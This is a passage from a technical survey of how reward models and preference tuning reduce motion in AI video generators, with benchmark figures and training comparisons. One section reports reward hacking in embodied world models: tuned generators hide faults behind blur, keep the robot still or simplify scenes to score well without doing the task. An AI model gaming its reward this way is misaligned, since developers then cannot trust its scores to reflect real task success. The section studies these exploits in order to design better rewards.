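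The weights for object motion are zero rather than negative because Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that sets any negative weight to zero and continues fitting. They did this because they attribute negative weights to overlap among the questions rather than to qualities that people dislike. The published weights therefore show that object motion added nothing to a clip's score, but not whether people dislike it once flaws are accounted for.

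Clips with a lively camera did slightly worse overall, yet the two questions about camera motion have positive weights. A weight of 0.112 means that, with all other answers equal, a highly dynamic camera raises the odds of winning by about 12 percent. Completely realistic movement raises them by about 55 percent. This pattern is consistent with viewers liking a moving camera but disliking the faults that tend to come with it. The evidence is weak, though, because the questions about camera motion overlap and the algorithm may have removed a negative weight on one of the others.

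### A vote on clips with the same content

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, asked people to choose between videos with the same content. An editing model changes an existing video to follow an instruction, such as changing a walking person's clothes. The researchers made altered copies of finished edits, keeping the length the same. A "hold-2" copy keeps every second frame and shows it twice, and a "hold-4" copy keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times. A third kind, the flow swap, warps the first frame to follow the motion of an unrelated video, so the copy has plenty of motion, but of the wrong kind.

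Twenty-five raters recruited through the online platform Prolific cast 500 votes on 100 pairs of clips from 30 source videos. They saw the editing instruction above each pair and chose the clip that "better executes the instruction." Answers of "about the same" did not count.

| Comparison | Share of votes for the original edit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original against hold-2 | 96% | 92–98% |
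| Original against hold-4 | 98% | 94–99% |
| Original against flow swap | 100% | 97–100% |
| Two genuine edits (votes for the first) | 62% | 48–74% |

The real uncertainty is larger than the intervals suggest, because they treat every vote as independent even though five people voted on each pair. The preference is still overwhelming. Every frame of a hold-2 copy also appears in the original, so the new clothes look equally good in both. Raters must have reacted to how the clip played, even though the question did not mention motion.

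This result is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues, whose labelers supposedly prefer the calmer clip, if people dislike flaws and also like movement. In independent pairs, they often have to choose between fewer flaws and better movement. In the editing study, the original had better movement and looked no worse.

Suppose motion adds $b$ points to a clip's appeal, a flaw subtracts $a$ points, and people choose between clips by the Bradley–Terry rule. A still, clean clip then beats a moving, flawed one with probability $\sigma(a-b)$, and a moving, clean clip beats a still, clean one with probability $\sigma(b)$. With the invented values $a=2$ and $b=1$, both probabilities are 73 percent.

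If four in five moving clips have a flaw, the still clip wins $0.8 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 0.27$, or 64 percent, of its comparisons with moving clips, and the labels seem to show that viewers dislike motion. If the generator improves until only one in five moving clips has a flaw, the still clip wins 36 percent, even though the viewers' tastes haven't changed.

### Lost motion or stutter?

The editing vote is weaker evidence for this explanation than it seems, because repeating frames hardly reduces how far things move. Suppose the dancer's foot moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 in successive frames. In the hold-2 copy, the positions are 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6. The foot covers almost the same distance in the same time, but it repeatedly pauses and jumps. At 24 frames per second, the hold-2 copy would look like a clip at 12 frames per second, and the hold-4 copy like one at 6.

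Li and colleagues call these copies motion-suppressed, but the dancer in them still completes her leap. The copies mainly lose smoothness. The vote therefore shows that people reject stutter, which Wu and colleagues' labelers would also have counted as a flaw, but not that people reject calm clips that play smoothly.

A better test would use a slower version without stutter. Li and colleagues made one, a fivefold slowdown that blends neighboring frames, but they showed it only to reward models. They also left fully frozen edits out of the human vote. Even a smooth slowdown would leave some ambiguity, because blending can blur moving edges and a slower clip may end before the action does.

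Ratings of unaltered edits are more informative about the amount of motion. Across 120 edits by eight editing models, human quality ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with the amount of motion, which is indistinguishable from zero, and +0.40 with how faithfully the motion followed the source video. The edits by TokenFlow and Text2Video-Zero moved most, but TokenFlow received the best average rating (5.70) and Text2Video-Zero the worst (2.94). People seem to want the right movement rather than as much as possible. Annotators of edits can judge what is right from the source video, while text-to-video annotators have only the prompt.

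Viewers also notice missing motion when asked about it. Wu and colleagues had participants compare clips from the ordinary DPO model and their own DenseDPO model, using the VideoJAM-bench prompts. Participants saw significantly more motion in the DenseDPO clips and rated the two models about the same on text alignment, visual quality and consistency. Because these prompts are about challenging motion, the similar text-alignment ratings suggest that a clip can lose much of its movement before people judge that it no longer fits the prompt.

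In *Latent Temporal Discrepancy as Motion Prior* (2026), three annotators compared 460 pairs of clips from the generator Wan 2.1 and from a version trained with a loss meant to improve its motion. They preferred the new version, mostly citing object motion as the reason. That could mean more movement or more believable movement. The study's example of a weakness in Wan 2.1 is a subject that moves in an implausible direction, which suggests that annotators preferred more believable movement.

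### Bias or true preference?

There is a good case that the annotators made no mistake, so "biased" may be a misleading word for them. They compared the clips using the criteria they had and chose the one they thought better. An arm that bends the wrong way can make a clip unusable, while a restrained performance may still be usable. This does not seem to be a personal quirk, since Tam and colleagues found that annotators agree most when one clip is unacceptable. Ordinary DPO also raised VisionReward's text-alignment score on both benchmarks, so training on the labels may have made the generator follow prompts better in some respects.

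Wu and colleagues selected their prompts for demanding movement, so a nearly still dancer lacks the main thing the user requested. A higher text-alignment score doesn't show that a clip contains that movement. VisionReward's alignment questions cover whether a clip meets all, most or some of the prompt's requirements, and a clip with the right dancer, costume and stage can meet most of them without a leap.

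Some evidence suggests that people value getting what they asked for. The system in *Beyond Trial-and-Error* selects clips partly by whether the requested action happens. It also penalizes two-second freezes, so a static clip cannot easily pass its consistency checks. People preferred its clips to baseline clips in up to 69 percent of comparisons, but the system also rewrites prompts and selects for visual quality, so better action may account for only part of this preference.

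An annotator who chooses a clip of a still dancer over one of a badly rendered leap may truly prefer that clip. But the vote is weak evidence that the annotator wants a generator that rarely makes dancers leap, because neither clip showed a clean leap. Preference tuning nevertheless makes the generator favor stillness on new prompts, including those for which it could have produced clean movement.

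The dataset can therefore fairly be called biased, in the statistical sense that motion and flaws occur together and a single label cannot separate them. The term does not suit the annotators. In the model above, their tastes stay the same, but their labels shift from favoring stillness to favoring motion as the generator improves. Labels collected on videos from an older, less capable generator could therefore discourage movement that a newer one renders well.

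Some people may also prefer calm clips for their own sake. Tam and colleagues found only 57 percent agreement among annotators on clean text-to-video pairs. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, that rate would imply a split of about 69 to 31 percent. Their figures don't show how much of the disagreement concerns motion, but a generator tuned on majority labels would go against the minority's taste either way.

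## Tests that freeze or slow a clip and ask a reward model to score it

A reward model trained on preference labels may learn to give still clips high scores, and its accuracy on ordinary preference pairs won't reveal this. The two clips in such a pair differ in many ways, so the model can pick the right one for reasons unrelated to motion, such as which generator made each clip. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used only the names of the two generators to predict the human labels in the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for VideoReward. These predictions were right 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 73.2 percent for VideoReward.

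A more direct test takes a finished clip, removes a known amount of motion, and scores both versions with the reward model. Both versions show the same subject and setting, so any difference in score should come from the edit.

Li, He and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test. People must notice the change and prefer the intended version, the change must affect only the property under test, and the altered clip must look like something a generator could produce. Copying frames largely meets the second condition because every copied frame comes from the original, but a freeze can remove flaws along with the motion. If the dancer's arm bends the wrong way in the third second, a clip that repeats only the first frame won't show it. A full freeze also may not meet the third condition, since generators rarely produce identical frames.

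### Frozen copies of generated clips

Wu and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 clips from those they had generated for ordinary DPO. They made a still version of each 121-frame clip by repeating one frame throughout. The table shows how often each reward model scored the still version above the original.

| Repeated frame | VisionReward | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 20.3% |
| 24 | 68.3% | 17.8% |
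| 48 | 69.8% | 17.7% |
| 96 | 69.1% | 17.9% |

A scorer that ignored motion would score near 50 percent, so the two models are biased in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how each model combines its separate judgments. VideoReward takes an unweighted average of the scores from its three heads. VisionReward uses weights fitted to people's overall choices, so the weights reflect any tendency people have to choose calmer clips. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend training reward models to predict separate dimensions instead of an overall verdict, but they call their analysis preliminary.

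Freezing a clip can raise its VisionReward score under the weights that Xu and colleagues published. Object motion has no weight, so stopping the dancer doesn't directly lower the score. Stopping a lively camera lowers it by at most 0.164. If the freeze also changes the answer to "Is the image quality very stable?" from no to yes, that adds 0.269. The same change for "Do objects keep their shape perfectly?" adds another 0.184.

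Points for matching the prompt could reverse this result. A yes on whether the video meets all the prompt's requirements is worth 0.954, and a still copy of a leap should not get it. But the still copies won about 70 percent of the time, so either VisionReward seldom withheld those points from them or many of the originals had not earned the points either.

The explanation for VideoReward is less convincing. A plain average weights the three heads equally, but each head also learned from human labels and can have its own bias.

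### The motion ladder

Li, Gao and colleagues tested several degrees of motion suppression and reported the scores from VideoReward's heads separately. They used the 120 human-rated edits from the VE-Bench collection discussed in the previous section. For each edit, they built a "motion ladder" of four versions: the original, the hold-2 and hold-4 copies described earlier, and a frozen copy that repeats the first frame. The capture rate is the share of edits for which one of the three altered copies gets the highest score.

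| Scorer | Capture rate |
|---|---|
| Composite of appearance and temporal terms | 97% |
| Composite without the temporal term | 62% |
| VideoScore | 80% |
| VideoReward, total score | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 98% |
| VideoReward, text-alignment head | 22% |

Three of the four versions are altered, so picking at random would give a capture rate of 75 percent. VideoScore and VideoReward's total do about as well as guessing. The full composite and the motion-quality head clearly favor less motion. The composite without its temporal term has a capture rate of 62 percent, which is somewhat better than chance and therefore not evidence of a bias toward stillness.

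The composite combines fit to the instruction, preservation of the source video and temporal consistency. Its two temporal measures are warping error and the similarity of DINO features between frames. Warping error uses optical flow to shift each frame onto the next, then measures the remaining mismatch. It fell from 33.2 on the originals to 23.4 on hold-2, 16.1 on hold-4 and 0.03 on the frozen copies. DINO similarity rose from 0.869 to 1.000. Each measure, used alone, ranked an altered copy first every time.

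Li, Gao and colleagues also compared the original clip with one altered copy at a time, suppressing motion in three further ways. One froze the middle 40 percent of the clip, another inserted four freezes of three frames each at random points, and the third was the smooth fivefold slowdown mentioned earlier. The table shows how often the original scored higher.

| Scorer | Hold-2 | Frozen | Middle frozen | Short freezes | Slowdown |
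|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite | 6% | 1% | 11% | 12% | 34% |
| VideoScore | 58% | 50% | 40% | 48% | 74% |
| VideoReward, total | 35% | 43% | 57% | 53% | 40% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 11% | 7% | 57% | 69% | 11% |

The slowdown test most closely resembles what preference tuning does to a generator, because it reduces movement without adding stutter. VideoReward's motion-quality head scored the slow copy higher than the original in 89 percent of cases, but it usually scored the original higher when the copy paused briefly and then continued. It seems to penalize interruptions and reward an even reduction in movement. VideoScore did much better on the slowdown, possibly because blending neighboring frames to slow the clip blurs moving edges.

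Across the unaltered edits, the motion-quality head's scores still correlated slightly and positively with the amount of motion (+0.15), so a correlation over a mixed collection can hide this kind of bias.

A general-purpose vision-language model made a different error. Li, Gao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to rate the four versions of edits by another model, UniVideo, from 1 to 7. The originals averaged 5.29, hold-2 copies 5.38, hold-4 copies 5.29 and frozen copies 3.71. The judge gave the frozen copy the lowest rating for every source video, but on average it rated the stuttering copies about as high as the originals.

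### Stutter in newer generated clips

Li, He and colleagues ran a similar test on 1,000 text-to-video clips from Wan 2.2, each with 81 frames at 16 frames per second. They kept 8 to 12 frames from each clip and held each frame until the next, so the picture jumped about every half second. Human raters picked the original in 93 percent of cases.

| Scorer | Original scored higher |
|---|---|
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 71.6% |
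| GPT-4.1 | 64.7% |
| PickScore | 54.2% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 34.9% |
| VisionReward | 31.7% |

PickScore is an image model that scores frames one by one, so a result near 50 percent is expected. VisionReward's figure looks worse than it is because the benchmark counts ties as errors. The model gave both versions the same score in about 44 percent of pairs, and in the rest it scored the original higher 56.9 percent of the time. Its main problem here was failing to detect the stutter, whereas in the test by Wu and colleagues it tended to score fully frozen copies above the originals. VideoScore v1.1 does tend to score the stuttering copy higher, with the original ahead in only 39.9 percent of pairs when ties are excluded.

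Some of these errors occur because a model receives too few frames. VideoReward takes ten frames from a clip of this length. It scored the original higher in about 58 percent of pairs with four frames, and in 82.3 percent with more. But VideoScore v1.1 takes 48 frames and VisionReward takes 24, and both did worse than VideoReward with ten, so having enough frames doesn't guarantee that a model uses them well.

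Giving the models more frames helped much less when the researchers cut a clip into six segments and shuffled them. People recognized the original every time, while no model got above 66.1 percent at any number of frames. A model can find repeated frames by comparing neighboring frames, but to notice that a dancer lands before she jumps, it has to relate distant parts of the clip.

### What a reward model's features contain

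A scorer can fail because it doesn't detect a change in motion, or because it detects the change but scores it wrongly. Li, Gao and colleagues investigated this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal features to test whether they contain a given piece of information. They probed their own base reward model, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, rather than VideoReward or VisionReward.

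They trained a separate probe for each kind of altered copy. They held out one source video at a time, trained the probe on the rest, and tested how well it distinguished the held-out original from its altered copy. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Altered copy | Probe accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 96.2% | 93.0–98.0% |
| Hold-2 | 52.9% | 46.6–59.1% |
| Hold-4 | 52.9% | 46.6–59.1% |

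Mild suppression also shifted the average features much less. The average for hold-2 copies was 1.00 from the average for originals, compared with 13.83 for frozen copies.

The model scored the original above its frozen copy only 57 percent of the time, even though its features clearly distinguished frozen clips from moving ones. Li, Gao and colleagues then trained it further on pairs from the ladder, which raised the figure to 73 percent for full freezes but left it at 47 percent on hold-2. The score had therefore poorly reflected information about full freezes that the features already contained, while a linear classifier could find little sign of mild stutter in them.

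These results led the researchers to build a reward model with an explicit motion input, which a later section covers. They caution that the probe does not show that the information is entirely absent, because a different classifier or different training data might find it. The probe also had a harder task than a reward model comparing two versions of one clip, because it received a single clip and had to separate the effect of stutter from differences between scenes. Subtracting one version's features from the other's would cancel much of the scene and might reveal a small but consistent difference.

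### Why the results for VideoReward differ

The published figures for VideoReward seem to contradict each other. In most of Wu and colleagues' comparisons, still copies beat the originals less than a fifth of the time, while on the ladder an altered copy came first 76 percent of the time. Part of the gap arises because the ladder has four candidates and Wu and colleagues' test has two. In direct comparisons on the ladder, frozen copies beat the originals 57 percent of the time. With only 120 edits, that is not clearly different from an even split, but it is nearly 40 points above Wu and colleagues' result for generated clips.

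The scores from VideoReward's three heads help explain the rest. Its total on the ladder is their sum, so we can find the average visual-quality score by subtracting the other two heads' published averages from the published average total. The table shows the change from the original edit.

| Score | Hold-2 | Hold-4 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | +0.32 | +0.32 | +0.52 |
| Text alignment | −0.32 | −0.34 | −0.59 |
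| Visual quality | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Total | +0.16 | +0.11 | +0.03 |

Freezing an edit raises the motion-quality score and lowers the text-alignment score by almost the same amount, so which version wins overall depends heavily on how much movement the prompt requires. An instruction to change someone's clothes can be satisfied without any movement, but the prompts that Wu and colleagues used call for demanding movement. On prompts that name an action, freezing should lower the text-alignment score further, which could keep the total in favor of the original even if the motion-quality head still scores the frozen copy higher. Wu and colleagues published win rates only for the total, so their results can't show whether it does.

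Prompts cannot explain the remaining disagreement, because the motion-quality head produces its score before the model processes the prompt. This head scored the original above the stuttering copy 71.6 percent of the time on Wan 2.2 clips, but only 11 percent of the time on VE-Bench edits for hold-2.

The type of clip may matter. VideoReward was trained only on text-to-video clips, so edited clips are outside its training data. Repeating frames also reduces flicker, so the head could score a flickering edit higher after the change, while a clean clip from a newer generator would have no flicker to reduce.

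Whether VideoReward can detect a stutter also depends on the kind of stutter. At its usual two frames per second, it can detect some of the half-second holds in the Wan 2.2 test. On a clip at 24 frames per second, it would sample every twelfth frame, and those frames are identical in the original, hold-2 and hold-4. Yet the motion-quality score rose by 0.32 for both hold-2 and hold-4, even though hold-4 holds each frame twice as long. This suggests that something besides the amount of stutter affected the scores, perhaps a small difference in which frames the model sampled.

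The most useful missing experiment would be to freeze and slow the same generated clips, then score them with all three VideoReward heads, using both prompts that name an action and prompts that don't. On present evidence, VideoReward's total score is usually higher for clips with motion when the prompt calls for it, but its motion-quality head alone is a poor guide to how much movement a clip should have.

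### From scoring to training

A bias found in these tests will not necessarily affect a generator in training. GRPO can only reinforce clips that the generator produces, so if none of the dancer clips in a group is nearly still, a high score for frozen clips has no effect on that group's update. Reward backpropagation follows the slope of the score around the current clip, and the score of a fully frozen copy is weak evidence of that slope.

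A win rate also doesn't show how much the scores differ. On the ladder, VideoReward's average total was only 0.03 higher for frozen copies than for originals, and larger differences in visual quality or fit to the prompt could easily outweigh that gap.

The composite scorer ranked an altered copy first for 97 percent of VE-Bench edits. But when Li, Gao and colleagues used it to choose the best of several natural outputs from UniVideo, they saw no comparable loss of motion, and when they tuned the generator CogVideoX-2b on it, motion rose by 19 percent.

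A good result on frozen copies also doesn't guarantee that tuning will preserve motion. Tuning can gradually reduce the motion in a generator's clips without ever producing a still one, and the test by Wu and colleagues did not include slowed versions. VideoScore scored the original above the smoothly slowed version in 74 percent of cases, yet tuning CogVideoX-2b on VideoScore reduced the generator's motion by 42 percent.

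## Training runs against video-level rewards, and what happened to motion

Tuning a generator on whole-clip scores often reduces the motion in its videos. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of tuning methods, attributes this to the rewards, which favor sharp, stable clips and so encourage cautious generation. The training runs partly support this explanation. Changing only the reward can change motion a great deal, but the same reward model has caused anything from no loss of motion to almost total loss, depending on how researchers trained with it.

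### DPO on automatically labeled pairs

*VideoDPO* (2024) introduced the method that, as described earlier, raised VideoCrafter2's VBench total but lowered its dynamic degree by about ten points. Yang and colleagues measured that loss of motion when they used VideoDPO as a baseline for a competing method. VideoDPO labels pairs with OmniScore, a combination of automatic scores. The original paper's runs used 10,000 user-written prompts and 3,000 training steps with a batch size of eight. T2V-Turbo and CogVideo also reached their best VBench totals with the method.

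Xu and colleagues used DPO on the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter versions of the open generator CogVideoX, labeling the preference pairs with their own VisionReward. For the smaller model, they made four clips for each of about 22,000 prompts, kept about 9,400 pairs and trained for around 500 steps. They kept a pair only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on every one of VisionReward's nine dimensions, a rule they call multi-dimensional preference optimization (MPO). On the larger model, they compared DPO with and without this rule, using about 5,000 pairs and 300 steps each time.

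| Generator | Labels | Dynamics | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | before tuning | 0.047 | 0.584 |
| CogVideoX-2B | VideoScore | 0.046 | 0.557 |
| CogVideoX-2B | VisionReward with MPO | 0.036 | 0.661 |
| CogVideoX-5B | before tuning | 0.053 | 0.653 |
| CogVideoX-5B | VisionReward | 0.034 | 0.741 |
| CogVideoX-5B | VisionReward with MPO | 0.042 | 0.721 |

VisionReward produced these scores as well as the training labels. In all three runs that used its labels, the score for preservation, which covers whether things keep their shape, rose while the score for dynamics fell.

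The dynamics score depends only on camera motion, because VisionReward gives object motion no weight. The table therefore shows that camera motion decreased, but not whether the people or objects being filmed moved less. The MPO rule also ignores differences in object motion, so a clip of a still dancer can win against a clip of a leaping one.

MPO did not fully protect camera motion either. The larger model's dynamics score fell by 36 percent without the rule and by 21 percent with it, even though no winner in the selected pairs had a lower dynamics score than the loser. The generator may have learned calmer camera work from differences too small to change a yes-or-no answer, or as a side effect of learning to make stable clips.

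Viewers did not necessarily mind. Xu and colleagues report that when people compared videos in pairs, text-to-video models tuned on VisionReward had a 31.6 percent higher win rate than the same models tuned on VideoScore.

### Three rewards on one generator

Wang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation*, give the clearest evidence that the choice of reward matters. They tuned the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 with GRPO against VideoReward and two other reward models:

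- UnifiedReward-Think is a vision-language model that reasons through a fixed checklist before it judges.
- UnifiedReward-Flex, their own model, starts from a version of UnifiedReward-Think and learns to choose its criteria to suit the prompt.

UnifiedReward-Flex compares two clips at a time. It always judges them on a few broad dimensions, such as fit to the prompt and visual quality, and breaks each into narrower questions suited to the prompt. It can also add dimensions, such as "Action Dynamics & Physics" for a prompt with a lot of physical contact. Another prompt described someone pouring from a kettle and specified a fixed camera. The model marked one clip down for moving the camera but gave it 8 for natural body movement. It gave the other clip 2 for body movement because the person was frozen except for one limb.

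GRPO needs one number per clip, so Wang and colleagues turned the comparisons into win rates. In a group of $G$ clips, clip $i$ gets

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\mathbf{1}[\,x_i \succ x_j\,]$$

which is the share of the other clips that it beats. They computed one advantage from the overall verdicts and another from the average over the fixed dimensions, then combined them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. Each group had six clips of 33 frames, and a small KL penalty kept the model near its starting point.

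| VBench score | Before tuning | VideoReward | UnifiedReward-Think | UnifiedReward-Flex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 58.6 | 41.6 | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.5 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Subject consistency | 96.6 | 96.7 | 96.4 | 96.9 |
| Aesthetic quality | 62.4 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Imaging quality | 64.9 | 66.5 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Human action | 79.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 79.9 |

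Wang and colleagues report that dynamic degree dropped with both VideoReward and UnifiedReward-Think, but the drop with UnifiedReward-Think was only 0.3 points. VBench normally uses five clips for each of 72 prompts, which would give each figure a sampling error of at least 2 to 3 points. Motion therefore stayed about the same with UnifiedReward-Think, while the other two rewards changed it by much more than chance would explain.

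UnifiedReward-Flex also increased motion without lowering smoothness or consistency. A generator can evidently improve on all of these measures at once, even though they correlate negatively across clips.

The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the criteria, because VideoReward scores one clip at a time and UnifiedReward-Flex compares pairs, so GRPO received the rewards in different forms. UnifiedReward-Think is closer in design to UnifiedReward-Flex, so the gap between 58.3 and 70.8 is better evidence for flexible criteria. But UnifiedReward-Flex was also trained on judgments by GPT-5.2 and on human preference labels, and either kind of extra training could have made it reward movement more.

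The gain also depended on the generator. When Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward-Flex to tune the newer Wan 2.2, dynamic degree barely changed, going from 80.0 to 80.5. The human-action score rose from 82.0 to 84.6, so the tuning did have some effect on what people in the clips did. Four in five clips had already passed the motion threshold before tuning, so more movement in those clips could not raise dynamic degree.

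### One reward, very different results

VideoReward reduced motion in the Wan 2.1 run, but two other groups got quite different results with it. *TeleBoost* (2026) applied GRPO with VideoReward to the smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter Wan 2.1. Dynamic degree rose from 56.94 to 58.33, if the results table is read in the order its caption gives. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), which proposes a different reinforcement-learning method, reports a near-total loss of motion.

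| Run with VideoReward | Dynamic degree before | Dynamic degree after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GRPO | 58.6 | 41.6 |
| *TeleBoost*, GRPO | 56.94 | 58.33 |
| *Velocity Matching* | 54.17 | 2.78 |

The figures in the last two rows are all multiples of 1/72, so they probably come from one clip for each of VBench's 72 prompts. If so, the *TeleBoost* run gained one dynamic clip, while the velocity matching run fell from 39 to 2. The starting figure for velocity matching comes from the pretrained model without classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that strengthens the prompt's influence.

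The velocity-matching paper notes that motion fell substantially even when the reward mixture included VideoReward's motion-quality head. That fits the tests on altered clips, in which this head usually scored smoothly slowed versions above the originals.

The length of training could explain part of the disagreement. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) tracked one base model's overall score on VBench-2.0, a later version of the benchmark, over a long run. With VideoReward as the training reward, the score rose early and then gradually declined, which the paper interprets as exploitation of the reward. A team that stops early may therefore see an improvement where a longer run would show a decline. The overall score doesn't show whether motion also rose and then declined.

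A generator can also exploit the motion-quality head without becoming still. *Helios* (2026) weighted each clip's loss by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is that head's score, while training a fast generator to imitate a slower one. Prompt-fit and aesthetic scores fell, and the clips flickered so badly that the team left reinforcement learning out of the final model. VideoReward receives too few frames to detect most such flicker.

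### Editing runs without a reward for motion

Li, Gao and colleagues tested whether the weaknesses they had found using frozen and stuttering copies mattered in optimization. Their composite reward has a term for temporal consistency but none for movement itself. They applied it in three ways to edits by the model UniVideo.

First, they used the composite to pick the best of several finished outputs made with different settings. This caused no comparable loss of motion.

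Second, they optimized the starting noise of a single clip without changing the generator's weights. For 40 steps they adjusted the noise until the clip looked like a reference edit. For another 80 steps they optimized the composite score with its appearance term capped, so only the temporal-consistency term could increase the score. Their motion measure fell 55 percent, from 0.044 to 0.020, while a CLIP-based score for fit to the instruction rose from 0.61 to 0.72. A vision-language model's ratings did not reflect the lost motion.

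This setup makes removing motion one of the easiest ways to gain reward. It shows that an optimizer can find the weakness, but not how often ordinary training would find it, since most training also rewards better appearance.

In the third test, which was closer to ordinary tuning, the researchers used reward backpropagation to train small added weight matrices in UniVideo, sending the gradient only through the last denoising step. That step mostly affects fine detail, but every step uses the same weights, so the update can also change the earlier steps that determine broad movement. Motion fell by 28 percent overall, and by 61 percent among edits that had real motion to begin with.

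The 61 percent figure seems to rest on very few videos. Li, Gao and colleagues report that their own motion-aware reward kept more motion than the composite on every source in this subset, with a one-sided sign test giving $p = 0.016$. When all $n$ sources agree, the test gives $p = (1/2)^n$, so $n$ must be 6. Choosing clips for their high initial motion could also exaggerate a later fall, because a clip with unusually high motion is likely to be followed by one with less. This selection effect cannot be the main explanation, since motion in the same sources changed by only 1 percent on average under the motion-aware reward.

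Li, Gao and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with CogVideoX-2b on eight sources. With VideoScore as the reward, motion fell on seven of the eight, and the average change was the 42 percent loss mentioned earlier. A reward based on optical flow reduced motion on all eight, by 88 percent on average. The composite reward, which had caused the large losses on UniVideo, increased motion by an average of 19 percent. They conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of reward and generator. With eight sources, one or two lively clips could account for a good part of that gain, but the result does contradict the idea that a reward biased toward stillness always produces still clips.

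The training method may matter too. Xu and colleagues also tuned the 2-billion-parameter CogVideoX on VideoScore, but they used DPO, and their dynamics score barely changed, from 0.047 to 0.046. Reward backpropagation can follow the reward's gradient toward less movement, while DPO learns only from differences within a fixed set of pairs. However, the other group measured optical flow, which registers any movement, while Xu and colleagues' score reflects only camera movement.

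### Exploits in embodied world models

An embodied world model generates video of what would happen if a robot carried out a task. A clip can look good and still be useless if the robot never grasps the object. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, tuned such models with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for image and video generators, using VideoReward and UnifiedReward-Flex as rewards. The scores fluctuated within a narrow range, and the clips hardly improved. Looking through the clips, the researchers found four recurring ways to score well without doing the task:

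- Blur, shadow or an object in front of the robot hid the part of the scene where a fault would show.
- The robot stayed almost still or made only trivial movements.
- The background became simpler, which left fewer things to get wrong.
- The clip appeared to follow the prompt but broke physical laws.

Hiding a fault and staying still work for a similar reason. A scorer that checks for errors detects none in a hand that closes out of view or never closes at all.

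The published example of the second exploit is not very convincing. UnifiedReward-Flex gave the nearly static clip a middling 2.76 out of 5 for fit to the prompt, and the prompt described little movement anyway. In the prompt, one arm holds a sofa cushion and makes slight adjustments while the other stays in place.

Li, Lin and colleagues also scored 80 clips outside training. Of these, 57 were automatically labeled as failures, 3 as impossible to judge because the essential action was not visible, and 20 as showing at least some progress. Both reward models gave positive scores to all 60 clips labeled as failures or impossible to judge. But neither scale seems designed to reach zero, since one nominally runs from 1 to 5 and the other converts a score with no fixed lower limit to the range from 0 to 1.

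In GRPO, a positive score for a failed clip does no harm if a successful clip in the same group scores higher, because the advantage subtracts the group's mean. It does harm when every clip in the group fails, because the update then reinforces whichever failure scores highest, which may be the still or hidden one. If all the failed clips score zero instead, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from that group.

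In the researchers' own reward, a vision-language model first describes the clip without knowing the task, then checks it against a list of requirements. The model gives the clip zero if it establishes a failure or cannot verify the essential action. With this rule, the system gave none of the 60 bad clips a positive score, compared with 48 without it, and it gave no zeros to the 20 clips that showed progress. The team developed the system on these same clips, so the result may not carry over to new ones.

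### Does cautious sampling explore too little motion?

Li, Lin and colleagues also blame the way GRPO samples clips. Developers try to prevent reward hacking by keeping new clips close to what the model already produces. If they do this by reducing the added noise everywhere, the clips in a group become nearly alike, and the generator rarely tries a different movement. The proposed remedy, DynDiff-GRPO, puts more noise where things move. It multiplies the usual noise at each position by

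$$M = r + (1-r)\,\frac{D + B}{2}$$

where $D$ is the estimated local change between neighboring frames on a scale from 0 to 1, $B$ is 1 in the most active regions and 0 elsewhere, and $r$ sets the minimum share of noise for a still background. A robot's hand thus varies more between clips than the table beneath it.

The researchers compared this with coefficient-preserving sampling (CPS), an existing method that does not single out moving regions, and with a version that shifted the mask to the wrong place. Accuracy on 913 questions about the robot's tasks was 85.63 percent with the correct mask, 84.03 percent with CPS and 83.25 percent with the shifted mask. The gain over CPS is modest, about 15 questions, but the shifted mask's lower score suggests that the location of the noise matters. Clips in a group also differed more from one another in their image features. None of these results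 measures the amount of motion.

Too little exploration better explains why tuning might fail to add motion than why it would reduce it. If the dancers in a group of clips all move equally, the reward differences come from something else, and the update does not directly favor stillness. Under a reward that favors calm clips, more varied sampling could even speed up the loss of motion, because the group would contain more calm clips to reinforce. Li, Lin and colleagues partly accept this, since they argue that exploration is safe only if verification improves with it.

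The runs by Wang and colleagues also count against a strong version of the claim. All six clips in a group started from the same noise, which limits how much their broad movement can differ. Yet dynamic degree fell by 17 points with one reward and rose by 12 with another.

### Other causes of still clips

Further training could reduce motion regardless of the preferences used. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) helps test this because it trains on selected videos without pushing the model away from losing ones. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned VideoCrafter2 on the winning clips from their preference pairs, dynamic degree fell from 42.50 to 40.06, about a quarter of the drop with VideoDPO. Wu and colleagues found that SFT on videos chosen for demanding movement left motion almost unchanged.

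The choice of videos could explain the difference. SFT on a generator's winning clips is a mild form of preference tuning, because a reward model picked those clips. SFT on videos selected for their motion should, if anything, increase motion. The 2.4-point fall is also small enough to be chance. SFT did not cause a loss close to DPO's in either study, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain most of DPO's loss. The comparison in Yang and colleagues' study is imperfect, however, because their own reward model chose the winners for SFT, while OmniScore labeled the pairs for VideoDPO.

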